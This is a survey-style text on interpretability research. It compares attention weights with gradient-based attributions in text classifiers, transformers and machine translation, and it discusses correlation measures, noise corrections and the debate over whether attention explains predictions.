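Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder argue in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) that Pearson's coefficient is better than rank correlation for comparing explanations. They invent an example in which two methods score the words of the review "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method's scores rise from 0.01 to 0.06 over the first six words, and it gives "great" 1.00. The other's fall from 0.06 to 0.01 over the same words, and it gives "great" 0.80. Both methods score "great" far above the other words, and Pearson's coefficient is 0.99.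 Kendall's rank correlation is −0.43 because the methods rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders.

Jukić and colleagues then compared DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and a variant of each on two kinds of text classifier, an LSTM with attention and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). They didn't include attention weights. The table shows the average agreement over all pairs of methods and five training runs.

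| Dataset | LSTM, Kendall | LSTM, Pearson | DistilBERT, Kendall | DistilBERT, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Question types | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Jukić and colleagues interpret the higher Pearson values as a sign that small differences between unimportant words had lowered Kendall's coefficient. The example is convincing, but the table is weaker evidence because the two coefficients are on different scales. For normally distributed scores, τ = (2/π) arcsin(r), so DistilBERT's Pearson correlation of 0.35 on question types corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.23 even without near ties. The actual Kendall correlation was somewhat lower, at 0.18. For the LSTM on subjective sentences, a Pearson correlation of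 0.66 corresponds to 0.46, but the actual Kendall correlation was higher, at 0.52. This is only a rough check because importance scores are rarely normally distributed, but it suggests that much of the gap between the coefficients comes from their different scales.

The choice of coefficient also didn't change their other main results. When they trained the networks to keep each word's internal vector close to its embedding, the correlations for DistilBERT rose to 0.51 to 0.60 by Pearson and 0.24 to 0.36 by Kendall. Agreement was lower on easy examples than on ambiguous ones (Pearson correlations of 0.28 and 0.48 for the subjective sentences), so the average depends on the mix of examples in the test set.

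There seems to be no direct reply to Jukić and colleagues, but other work limits how far their argument applies. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, also show a review for which several methods highlight roughly the same words, although the average Kendall correlation is 0.01. But they got similar results when they repeated their comparison of attention with other methods, using Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients instead of Kendall's. Near ties therefore can't explain all the disagreement they measured. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) points out that Pearson's coefficient is unstable when scores hardly vary, as in a nearly uniform row of attention weights.

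Cosine similarity is another alternative to rank correlation, but it can be misleading for scores that are never negative. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2021) compared attention weights with gradient-based importance in image networks. For most images, Kendall's coefficient was about 0.05 and the cosine was above 0.7. The high cosine may be only weak evidence of agreement, because two long lists of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. Pearson's coefficient would be close to zero for such lists because it subtracts each list's average first.

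Pearson's coefficient is a reasonable way to check whether two methods give the largest scores to the same items. However, one very large shared score can bring it close to 1, so it is a poor measure of whether the methods agree on the order below the first few items. Reporting it alongside a rank correlation takes almost no extra work.

### Correcting for noise

Noise limits the correlation that two methods can reach. If each score is the sum of a stable part and independent noise, the noise leaves the covariance of the two scores unchanged but increases their variances. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from the stable part. With reliabilities R₁ and R₂,

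r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁R₂).

If two rankings have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, their observed correlation can be at most √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.65, even if their stable parts agree perfectly. An observed correlation of 0.45 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this correction in 1904. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses a version that corrects for noise in only one of the two variables, the output of retrained models.

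Estimating reliability requires repeated measurements. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained each network ten times with different random starting values and averaged the correlations between the copies' predictions over all 45 pairs. For human ratings, the study split the raters into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. Half the raters give a noisier average than all of them, so the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts the correlation r between the halves into the reliability of the full group's average. For example, a correlation of 0.6 becomes a reliability of 0.75.

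The kind of repetition to use when estimating reliability depends on the question. If a biologist wants to know what networks of this type tend to learn, differences between retrained copies count as noise. Arends and colleagues found reliabilities as low as 0.41, and two gradient methods that each had that reliability could not correlate above 0.41 across copies. If the question is about one particular network, retrained copies are irrelevant, and the noise comes from which cells or texts the researcher averaged over. The researcher can then estimate reliability by splitting those examples in half and comparing the rankings from each half.

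The correction fails when the noise in the two scores is correlated. Attention and gradients from the same training run both reflect that run's random variation, which can raise their correlation. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.28 between two scores from the same run and recommends taking the two scores from different runs. The correction can also produce impossible values. In one of the paper's comparisons of two scores for training images, the simple correction gave a correlation above 1 for 70 of 100 image classes. Reports should therefore give both the corrected and uncorrected values.

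### Correcting for a shared cause

Two scores can also correlate because both depend on something else. In a DNA or protein model, both attention and gradients may be large for positions that are close together. The partial correlation measures what remains after removing the linear effect of distance from both scores. If A and B are the two scores and D is distance, it is

r(AB·D) = (r(AB) − r(AD) r(BD)) / √((1 − r(AD)²)(1 − r(BD)²)).

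If the two scores correlate at 0.5 and each correlates at 0.7 with distance, their partial correlation controlling for distance is (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51 ≈ 0.02, so nearly all the agreement could come from distance. If each score's correlation with distance were 0.6 instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.22, so small errors in those two correlations can change the conclusion.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, used partial correlation to test whether medical image models rely on signs of a patient's sex. They ranked the regions of each image by importance and took each region's median rank over all images. They then correlated the rankings from a model that predicts disease and a model that predicts sex, controlling for the ranking from a disease model trained on balanced data. For chest X-rays,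 the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92 when almost all the sick patients in the training data were of one sex, and it moved toward zero as the data became more balanced. The plain correlation was less sensitive to this change.

Correcting for distance with a partial correlation leaves the agreement that distance can't explain, but it removes only linear effects and can remove too much. Residues close together in a protein chain often do touch, so the correction also discards some correct predictions that both methods share.

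Shared causes also change the chance level of an overlap. If both methods choose their top 20 only from the 100 nearest of 1,000 positions, two otherwise unrelated lists share 20²/100 = 4 positions on average, compared with 0.4 if they choose from all 1,000, so an overlap of 2 would be half the chance level. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, similarly points out that maps with no information about an image still have a structure that depends on the network. It recommends measuring the chance level by running random maps through the same procedure. In Sheng and Fu's proof models, groups of connections had a Jaccard index of 0.163, but random choices that favored high-scoring groups reached 0.155.

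### What to report

Sheng and Fu ask researchers who compare the internal parts of networks to state how they scored and selected the parts, how they broke ties and which random baseline they used. For attention and gradients, readers also need to know the number of items, how the researchers treated signs, whether they pooled or averaged the examples, and how reliable each score is. The results should include at least one correlation over all items and the overlap between the top N items in each ranking, with N chosen in advance, each calculated before and after correcting for obvious shared causes such as distance.

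An informative report might read: "Over 1,000 pairs per cell, the average Spearman correlation between attention and absolute gradients was 0.30, and 0.12 after correcting for distance. The two top-20 lists shared 2.0 pairs on average, compared with 0.4 for random lists and 1.1 for random lists with the same distances. Split-half reliabilities were 0.6 for attention and 0.7 for gradients." With these invented figures, the two methods would agree weakly, but more than expected from chance and distance, and noise would explain only part of their disagreement.

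## Measurements on text classifiers and the dispute over their meaning

Researchers first compared attention weights with gradients in recurrent text classifiers, where the two agreed only modestly. In the transformers tested since, agreement has ranged from almost none to a rank correlation of about 0.6, depending on the model and the scores. The dispute over what such numbers mean goes back to *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which treated low agreement as evidence against using attention to explain a model's predictions.

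### Attention and gradients in recurrent networks

Jain and Wallace trained networks on seven classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and one task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The texts ranged from eight-word stories to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words.

Most of their networks process the text with a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that go through the words in opposite directions, so the vector at each position can contain information from the whole text. For comparison, they trained averaging networks, which transform each word's embedding separately. In both kinds, a single attention layer then averages the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

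Their gradient score for a word is the absolute derivative of the output with respect to the word's entry in a list of zeros and ones that marks which vocabulary word is present. By the chain rule, this equals the absolute value of gradient × input for the word's embedding. They held the attention weights fixed when differentiating, which removes the weight path. In their view, this shows how the output responds to a word if the attention weights stay as shown in the heatmap. They also used leave-one-out, a form of ablation that deletes one word at a time and records the change in the prediction.

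The table shows average Kendall correlations for some of the tasks. A range gives the lowest and highest average among the classes.

| Dataset | Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging network | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of longer film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
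| 20 Newsgroups | Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Anemia | Chronic or acute, from hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN | Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.39 means that the two methods put about 70 percent of word pairs in the same order. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to 55 percent, slightly above the 50 percent expected by chance, and 0.69 corresponds to about 85 percent.

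The high agreement for the averaging networks fits the formula for a single attention layer, since no earlier layer has mixed the words. On the classification tasks, these networks had much higher agreement than the recurrent ones and about the same accuracy, though they were much worse at answering questions.

Statistical significance is a poor measure of how strong the agreement is here. The average correlations for IMDB and SST were almost the same, but the correlation was significant for nearly every IMDB review and for fewer than 60 percent of the SST reviews. IMDB reviews are about nine times as long, so a weak correlation is easier to detect in them.

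In the BiLSTM networks, gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated more strongly with each other than with attention weights. On average, the Kendall correlation between gradients and leave-one-out was about 0.25 higher than the correlation between gradients and attention, and more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between leave-one-out and attention. The one exception was SNLI, where leave-one-out did not match gradients better than it matched attention.

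Jain and Wallace use this gap to answer the objection that the order of unimportant words had added noise. They argue that such noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. This is a fair answer, but attention might still order the unimportant words more randomly than the other two methods do. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that attention and gradients might agree well on the top few words.

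### Changing the attention weights

Jain and Wallace also tested whether a network's prediction depends on its particular attention weights. They kept the vectors at all positions fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had received most of the attention.

They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights on a scale from 0 to 0.69, and for many texts they found weights whose difference from the originals was near the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered ones highlighted "was", yet the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 both times.

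A network can behave this way when its vectors are nearly interchangeable. Suppose three positions would produce scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 if each received all the attention. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 2.00, and swapping the first two weights gives 2.07. If the three scores were 2.0, −3.0 and 0.5 instead, the same swap would change the score from 1.35 to −2.15.

Discharge summaries that the network classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights changed these predictions considerably, and it was hard to find very different weights that preserved them. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few highly indicative words decide these cases. Attention also agreed better with the other two measures on this task.

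### From low agreement to "attention is not explanation"

The argument from these results to the paper's title has five steps:

1. A faithful explanation gives high scores to the inputs responsible for the output.
2. Gradients and leave-one-out measure this responsibility well enough that a faithful explanation should correlate with them.
3. In recurrent networks, attention correlates with them only weakly.
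4. If attention explained the output, very different attention weights should produce a different output.
5. Very different weights often produce nearly the same output.

Jain and Wallace conclude that attention weights do not in general explain the predictions of such networks. Most of the later dispute is over whether gradients are a suitable standard and what can be concluded from the altered weights, not over the measurements.

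Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and they say that how strong a correlation should be is subjective. Without a threshold, it is hard to say whether a correlation of 0.39 is too low. They argue that poor agreement with several measures should at least make people cautious about attention, which seems right for the BiLSTM networks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, mainly dispute the inference from altered weights. A network uses trained parameters to compute its attention weights from its vectors, but Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text and left everything else in place. It may be that no trained network would produce the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had conceded that the network's own attention parameters might make such weights unlikely.

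Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to reproduce the original networks' predictions using different attention weights. They then used the weights from both sets of networks to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. The original networks' weights improved its performance more than the new ones did, which suggests that the original weights contained real information about the words.

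They also dispute that a second explanation refutes the first, since a prediction may have several valid explanations. Sarpong and Commey describe them as treating attention as one plausible hypothesis without claiming that it is unique. Many users of attention heatmaps make a stronger claim, since someone who presents "waste" as the reason for a prediction usually means that "was" is not the reason.

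In another check, they set all the attention weights equal. On AG News and 20 Newsgroups, the networks did about as well as with learned weights. If a task hardly needs attention, we shouldn't expect shuffling the weights to change much, and the result is weak evidence about tasks that do need it. 20 Newsgroups also has the lowest agreement between attention and gradients of the classification tasks.

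Bastings and Filippova also reject attention as a way to find the important inputs, because gradients and ablation are meant to measure an input's importance to the output and attention weights aren't. If that is right, the case against attention doesn't depend on its low agreement with those measures. High agreement would also be a weak defense of attention, because one could use the gradient instead. They still see value in studying attention to learn how a network works internally. They also ask researchers to specify who an explanation is for and what it should achieve, which much of the dispute had left open.

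### Similar hidden states as a cause

If the hidden states (the vectors at different positions) are too similar, training a network to keep them apart should raise the agreement between attention and gradients. Mohankumar and colleagues tested this with their penalty for similar states. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose by a relative 65 percent on average across 14 datasets.

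That average depends heavily on two tasks where the correlation started low. It rose from 0.16 to 0.70 on a question-answering task that requires two supporting facts, and from 0.19 to 0.58 on pairs of questions from Quora. The median gain was about 31 percent, and the mean correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.76.

Attention also became more important to the predictions. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the output substantially. The researchers also used a test that Serrano and Smith had introduced in 2019, removing hidden states in order of attention until the decision changed. They needed to remove far fewer than before. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6 to 3.1 percent. Accuracy stayed within about 8 percent of its original value.

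This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of existing networks, because the researchers changed the similarity deliberately. But states can be mixed without being similar, since two vectors can point in different directions even when each contains information from the whole text. On the simplest question-answering task, the network trained with the penalty answered every question correctly, compared with 42 percent for a network that doesn't share information between words. The penalized network's states must therefore still have contained context, yet its attention and gradients had a correlation of 0.91. So mixing doesn't by itself prevent attention and gradients from agreeing. The problem may be redundancy, when many positions contain nearly the same information.

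Some of the results don't fit even this narrower explanation. On SNLI, the average cosine between the states and their mean fell from 0.56 to 0.12, but agreement also fell. Across the 14 ordinary networks, agreement was higher when the states were more similar (correlation about 0.54), which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The tasks differ in many other ways, including text length, so this comparison is weak evidence. The penalty may also work partly by changing which words the network attends to, as the drop for punctuation suggests.

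For 20 Newsgroups, Mohankumar and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between attention and gradients in an ordinary LSTM, before adding the penalty, while Jain and Wallace report a Kendall correlation of about 0.1 in a BiLSTM. The networks and gradient scores weren't identical, but the gap suggests that attention and gradients may have agreed on a few high-scoring words and disagreed on the rest.

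### When no two methods agree

Neely and colleagues asked whether attention is unusual in agreeing so poorly with other methods. They used nearly the same BiLSTM as Jain and Wallace, and also DistilBERT, for which they computed attention rollout from the [CLS] token. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values from game theory. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. The comparison covered 500 examples from each of five datasets and three training runs per model.

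The table shows the range of average Kendall correlations. The last column leaves out the two pairs that compare a version of SHAP with the method it builds on.

| Model | Input | Attention and another method | Two other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | One text | 0.11–0.25 | 0.44–0.87 |
| BiLSTM | Two texts | 0.01–0.32 | 0.16–0.50 |
| DistilBERT | One text | 0.05–0.25 | 0.04–0.29 |
| DistilBERT | Two texts | 0.05–0.27 | 0.00–0.23 |

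For DistilBERT, attention correlated with the other methods about as strongly as they did with one another. On IMDB, for example, attention rollout had a correlation of 0.25 with DeepLIFT, while integrated gradients had 0.14. The two versions of SHAP approximate the same quantity, yet their correlations with each other were only 0.04 to 0.18. A low correlation with any one of these methods therefore doesn't count against attention in particular.

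Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods, a practice they call "agreement as evaluation". They trace it to Jain and Wallace and find it in later work, including papers by Mohankumar and colleagues and by Abnar and Zuidema. They object that no method is an established standard for comparison, and that there may be no single correct ranking. For example, when two words together make one sentence contradict another, it is unclear which word should rank higher.

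Their case is strong for transformers and weaker for the networks that the dispute began with. For the BiLSTM on single texts, the other methods agreed with each other but not with attention. Several of those methods are related because they use gradients or something close to them. But LIME works by removing words, and on SST its correlation was 0.50 with integrated gradients and only 0.13 with attention. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding that gradients and leave-one-out agree better with each other than with attention.

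Agreement between attention and the gradient-based methods was also lower, at 0.11 to 0.14, than the roughly 0.39 Jain and Wallace had found on the same film reviews. The choice of gradient score may explain much of the difference, especially since Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed.

### Transformers since 2025

Newer studies have mostly used larger transformers, and many combine attention with gradients before comparing the rankings. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ranking words: gradient × input, and the attention weight from [CLS] multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The two top-20 lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.30, which means they shared about 9 of 20 words.

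Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues suggest that agreement between explanation methods indicates how certain the model is, but their study is too small to support this. They compared the methods on one abstract per category, and the model had classified all five abstracts correctly. Averaged over five methods, agreement was lowest for general medical conditions, the category in which the model found only 6 percent of the cases. But for the two scores above, agreement was lowest for an abstract about the nervous system, at 0.12, compared with 0.28 for general conditions.

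The highest recent correlation between attention and gradient rankings comes from a language model rather than a classifier. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, ranked the tokens of a document by the attention they receive in Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over all heads and receiving positions. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head passes on from that token. They then ranked the tokens by gradient, using the summed sizes of the derivatives of all the model's outputs with respect to each token. After they removed the effect of position, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.64 over 85 documents. It was 0.53 with plain attention weights, and close to zero when the two rankings came from different documents.

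These rankings measure a token's overall importance, so the result doesn't show that attention and gradients agree about pairs of tokens. Averaging over so many heads and positions may also cancel differences that matter for a single prediction.

Much of the agreement between gradient and attention rankings may come from the text. Maiorca and colleagues also computed gradient rankings for Mamba and RWKV-4, two kinds of language model without attention. These matched the attention rankings of transformers about as well as a transformer's gradient rankings did. Some tokens seem to matter to any good language model, and both methods detect them. Researchers comparing pair scores would therefore do well to correct for each token's overall importance.

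Other recent results challenge the assumption that gradients should be the standard. In *Reading Why*, Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) trained a small softmax transformer on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators highlighted the words that justify each answer. They deleted the top-ranked word from each of 1,000 sentence pairs and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Ranking | Answers changed by deleting the top word |
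|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 14% |
| Integrated gradients | 31–32% |
| Attention | 34% |
| Attention × gradient | 40% |
| Leave-one-out | 55% |
| Random | 5–6% |

Judging attention in this model by its correlation with gradient × input would have meant using the worse ranking to judge the better one. In a second transformer, which uses neither softmax nor layer normalization, gradient × input was the better ranking, changing 43 percent of the answers compared with 31 percent for attention. Layer normalization may partly explain the difference, because Ali and colleagues showed that it can shrink gradient × input almost to zero.

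Which method ranks words better can also depend on how researchers remove the words. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20 percent of words that each method ranked highest and compared the resulting prediction with predictions from random sets of words of the same size. They tested seven language models on four datasets. When they deleted the other words on SST-2, attention beat random sets more often than gradients did for all seven models.

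But for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, whether attention or gradients did better depended on how the researchers removed the other words. When they deleted those words, attention beat 86 percent of the random sets and gradients beat 84 percent. When they replaced them with words from other texts, attention beat only 43 percent, while gradients still beat 83 percent. With deletion, 18 of the 56 rankings did worse than random sets, and 14 of those 18 were gradient rankings.

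*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, a 2025 paper, found instead that methods using only attention did notably worse than gradient methods, and that Shapley-based methods did best. In a preliminary analysis of a few sentences, attention weights also correlated weakly and inconsistently with Shapley scores for interactions between words. The derivatives of the output with respect to the attention weights correlated more strongly. Recent measurements therefore don't establish either attention or gradients as the standard for judging the other in transformers.

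Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition. This check mainly tests plausibility. For three models on e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between how well a ranking matched the annotators' words and how well it did against random sets. Tongloy and colleagues found that a ranking that put the last words of a sentence pair first matched the annotators better than any ranking from a model, with 59 percent of the top words in common. Yet deleting the last token changed the model's answer in only 6 to 8 percent of pairs.

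## Word alignment and the use of context in language models

Researchers have no agreed ranking of word importance for checking attention weights or gradients in text classifiers. Two other language tasks come closer to providing a reference, and both link parts of the input to parts of the output. In machine translation, people can mark which source word each translated word corresponds to. When a language model answers a question about a document, researchers can remove a passage and measure how much less likely the answer becomes.

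### Reference alignments and the alignment error rate

A word alignment is a set of links between the words of a sentence and the words of its translation. Annotators usually distinguish sure links from possible ones, because some words have no exact counterpart. In "Er geht nach Hause" and "He is going home", the link between "Er" and "He" is sure, but an annotator might mark the link between "geht" and "is" as only possible.

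The alignment error rate compares a method's links with these reference links. If A is the set of links from the method, S the set of sure links and P the set of all links that the annotators accept, sure or possible, then

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|),

where the bars count the links in a set. Suppose the annotators mark four sure links and two more as possible, and a method produces five links, of which three are sure, one is possible and one is wrong. The error rate is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4) = 0.22, or 22 percent. Missing a sure link or adding a wrong one raises the rate. A method doesn't have to find the links that are only possible, since one that produces exactly the four sure links has an error rate of 0.

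Attention and gradients give a score to each pair of source and translated words. The usual way to turn these scores into links is to match each translated word with its highest-scoring source word, so the error rate doesn't depend on how the other source words rank.

### Gradients against attention in translation

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that attention weights have a basic flaw as word alignments because a translation network computes them before it chooses the next word. The weights are therefore the same for any two candidate words, even if the candidates translate different source words. A gradient is computed from the probability of a particular word, so it can differ between candidates.

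They trained convolutional networks, LSTMs and Transformers, all with attention from the translation to the source, on three language pairs in both directions. To use the human alignments, they had each network score the annotators' translation word by word instead of generating its own. For the Transformer, they averaged the last layer's attention over its heads. They used two gradient scores, the mean absolute derivative over a word's embedding and signed gradient × input. They also computed both with SmoothGrad, averaging over 30 noisy copies of the input. The table shows the German-to-English error rates in percent.

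| Score | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Gradient × input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Mean absolute gradient, smoothed | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Gradient × input, smoothed | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

Smoothed gradient × input had a lower error rate than attention for all three architectures in all six translation directions. When the links from both directions were combined, the convolutional network's error rate was 22.3 percent. That is better than fast-align (27.0), a standard alignment program, and close to the best one, GIZA++ (21.4).

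Without smoothing, gradient × input did worse than attention for the LSTM and the Transformer in every translation direction. Ding and colleagues conclude that the Transformer is so nonlinear that its gradient at one point is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. Adding the same noise and averaging the attention weights usually raised attention's error rate, so averaging alone doesn't explain why smoothing helped the gradients. Ding and colleagues chose the amount of noise using 30 of the German–English test sentences, which slightly favors the smoothed scores for the Transformer.

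The sign mattered too, at least in the convolutional network. In one German sentence, "nur" ("only") had a large absolute gradient for the English word "should", though the translation left "nur" out. The signed score was strongly negative, meaning "nur" made "should" less likely. A person aligning the sentences would link only words that support each other. But in the Transformer, signed and unsigned smoothed scores did about equally well.

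Ding and colleagues also tested the methods on translations that the networks generated themselves, using an automatic aligner's output as the reference alignments. The error rates were mostly lower, and smoothed gradient × input still performed best. For the Transformer from German to English, its error rate was 26.6 percent, compared with 50.2 percent for attention.

### Did the lead of gradients last?

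For the Transformer, the gradients' lead seems to have come largely from a poor way of reading attention. Kobayashi and colleagues, who also translated German to English, reduced attention's error rate to 25.0 percent by choosing the best layer, weighting by the value vectors, and moving to the next row, in which the network receives the English word as input. The smoothed gradients had an error rate of 36.4 percent. The two studies trained separate networks, so a gap of a point or two would mean little, but this one is more than 11 points.

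Moving to the next row also answers the objection that attention can't depend on the chosen word, because by then the network has received that word. But the weights in that row show which inputs the network attends to after receiving the word, whereas the gradient concerns the word's prediction. That row may therefore be preferable for finding an alignment, but there is less reason to prefer it for explaining why the network chose a word.

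Attention's better result also required knowing which layer to use. The average layer did far worse even with value vectors, so a researcher without reference alignments could easily pick a layer that does worse than the gradients. The comparison covers only Transformers, so it doesn't show that a better reading of attention would outperform gradients in the convolutional networks, where the gradients did best.

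A low alignment error rate doesn't prove faithfulness either. Ding and colleagues write that errors may occur because the network hasn't learned the alignment, the method fails to recover it, or the alignment is ambiguous. Their experiment can't distinguish these causes, and they suggest testing gradient methods on simpler tasks, such as subject-verb agreement.

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, ran such a test on models that predict the next word. A gradient score passed if the noun it ranked highest matched the predicted verb in number (singular or plural). On newspaper sentences, plain gradient × input passed 55 percent of the time for a Transformer, hardly more often than random scores would. Integrated gradients passed 73 percent of the time and SmoothGrad 84 percent. The study didn't include attention, but it confirms that a comparison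 using only the plain derivative can understate how well gradients work.

### Teaching a second network with attribution maps

Human alignments may also differ from the way a network translates. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, therefore tried a test that doesn't need human alignments. They reasoned that a good map of which source words matter for each translated word should help a second network produce the same translation.

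They took a trained translation model as the teacher and computed its source-to-target maps with eight methods. For each method, they trained a new student network on 220,000 sentence pairs and combined the maps with the student's attention scores before the softmax. They tried adding, averaging and multiplying the two, and replacing the scores with the map. The student also received a map for each test sentence. They then scored its translations with BLEU, which measures the overlap in word sequences with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

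The table gives the results for multiplication, with Marian-MT as the teacher and English as the target language. "Encoder" means that the maps went into the layers that process the source sentence, and "cross" means that they went into the attention from the translation to the source. Value zeroing is a form of ablation that sets one position's value vector to zero and measures how much another position's vector changes.

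| Map | German, encoder | French, encoder | German, cross | French, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 25.6 | 19.9 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 24.7 | 26.3 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 28.6 | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 28.5 | 31.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 26.3 | 27.7 |
| Plain gradient | 33.8 | 37.9 | 26.1 | 27.8 |
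| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 26.1 | 27.7 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 21.8 | 25.2 |

In the encoder, attention and value zeroing ranked highest, followed by the gradient at the last encoder layer and then the other gradient methods. The ranking was similar for Arabic and when the student had to reproduce the teacher's translations instead of human ones. Random maps lowered the score to 23.0 for German, so the gains came from the content of the maps.

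Nourbakhsh and colleagues take this as evidence that attention captures the alignment better, but there is reason to doubt this. The teacher's maps depend on the correct translation, and the student receives them during the test. A map can therefore raise the student's BLEU score by leaking information about the correct translation, so a high score doesn't mean that the student translates well.

The results also depend heavily on where the maps are injected. The encoder's attention table relates source words to one another, so a map from source to target has no obvious meaning there. Such a map fits more naturally in cross-attention, where the ranking of the methods partly reversed. Maps from integrated gradients raised the French score by 4.7 points, while maps from attention weights lowered it by 7.2. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the maps, which fit one fixed translation, interfere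 once the student model starts to produce a different one. That could explain the small gains in cross-attention, but not why attention maps did worse than integrated gradients.

The study also tested the gradient methods in a weak form. It reduced each word's vector of scores to its L2 norm, which removes the sign even from gradient × input, and it didn't use SmoothGrad. Keeping the sign and using SmoothGrad were the choices that had helped most in at least some of Ding and colleagues' networks.

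With a larger teacher, mBART, value zeroing did best. Attention still raised the German score from 26.1 to 39.0 when the student multiplied mBART's attention by its own scores, but the other three ways of combining them gave slightly lower scores than using no map. mBART gives most of its attention to the last source token, whatever the translated word is, which makes that token an attention sink.

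### Agreement on the top three words

To find out why some maps helped more than others, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reconstruct each kind of map from the source sentence and its translation. They compared the reconstruction with the real map in three ways. The top-three overlap was the share of each translated word's top three source words that appeared in both maps. Kendall's correlation measured how well the reconstruction preserved the order of the real map's top three words. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two whole distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical.

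Across the eight methods, the student's BLEU score correlated strongly with the top-three overlap (0.88 to 0.97) and with agreement on the order of the top three (0.74 to 0.95). Its correlation with the divergence was only 0.27 to 0.56 and in the wrong direction, since maps with worse reconstructions tended to help slightly more. This was largely due to value zeroing, which combined a very high divergence with large gains.

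This supports using top-N overlap when only the best few pairs matter, as in alignment. But the overlap here is between a map and its reconstruction, so the result doesn't measure how well attention agrees with gradients. The correlations are also less certain than they look, because they come from only eight methods, several of them closely related. Finally, the reconstructing network produces its maps with an attention layer, which may make attention maps easier for it to reproduce, whatever their quality.

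### Which passage did the answer rely on?

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a given text led a language model to its answer. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from finding a passage that supports the answer. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement, the misread sentence caused the statement even though no passage supports it.

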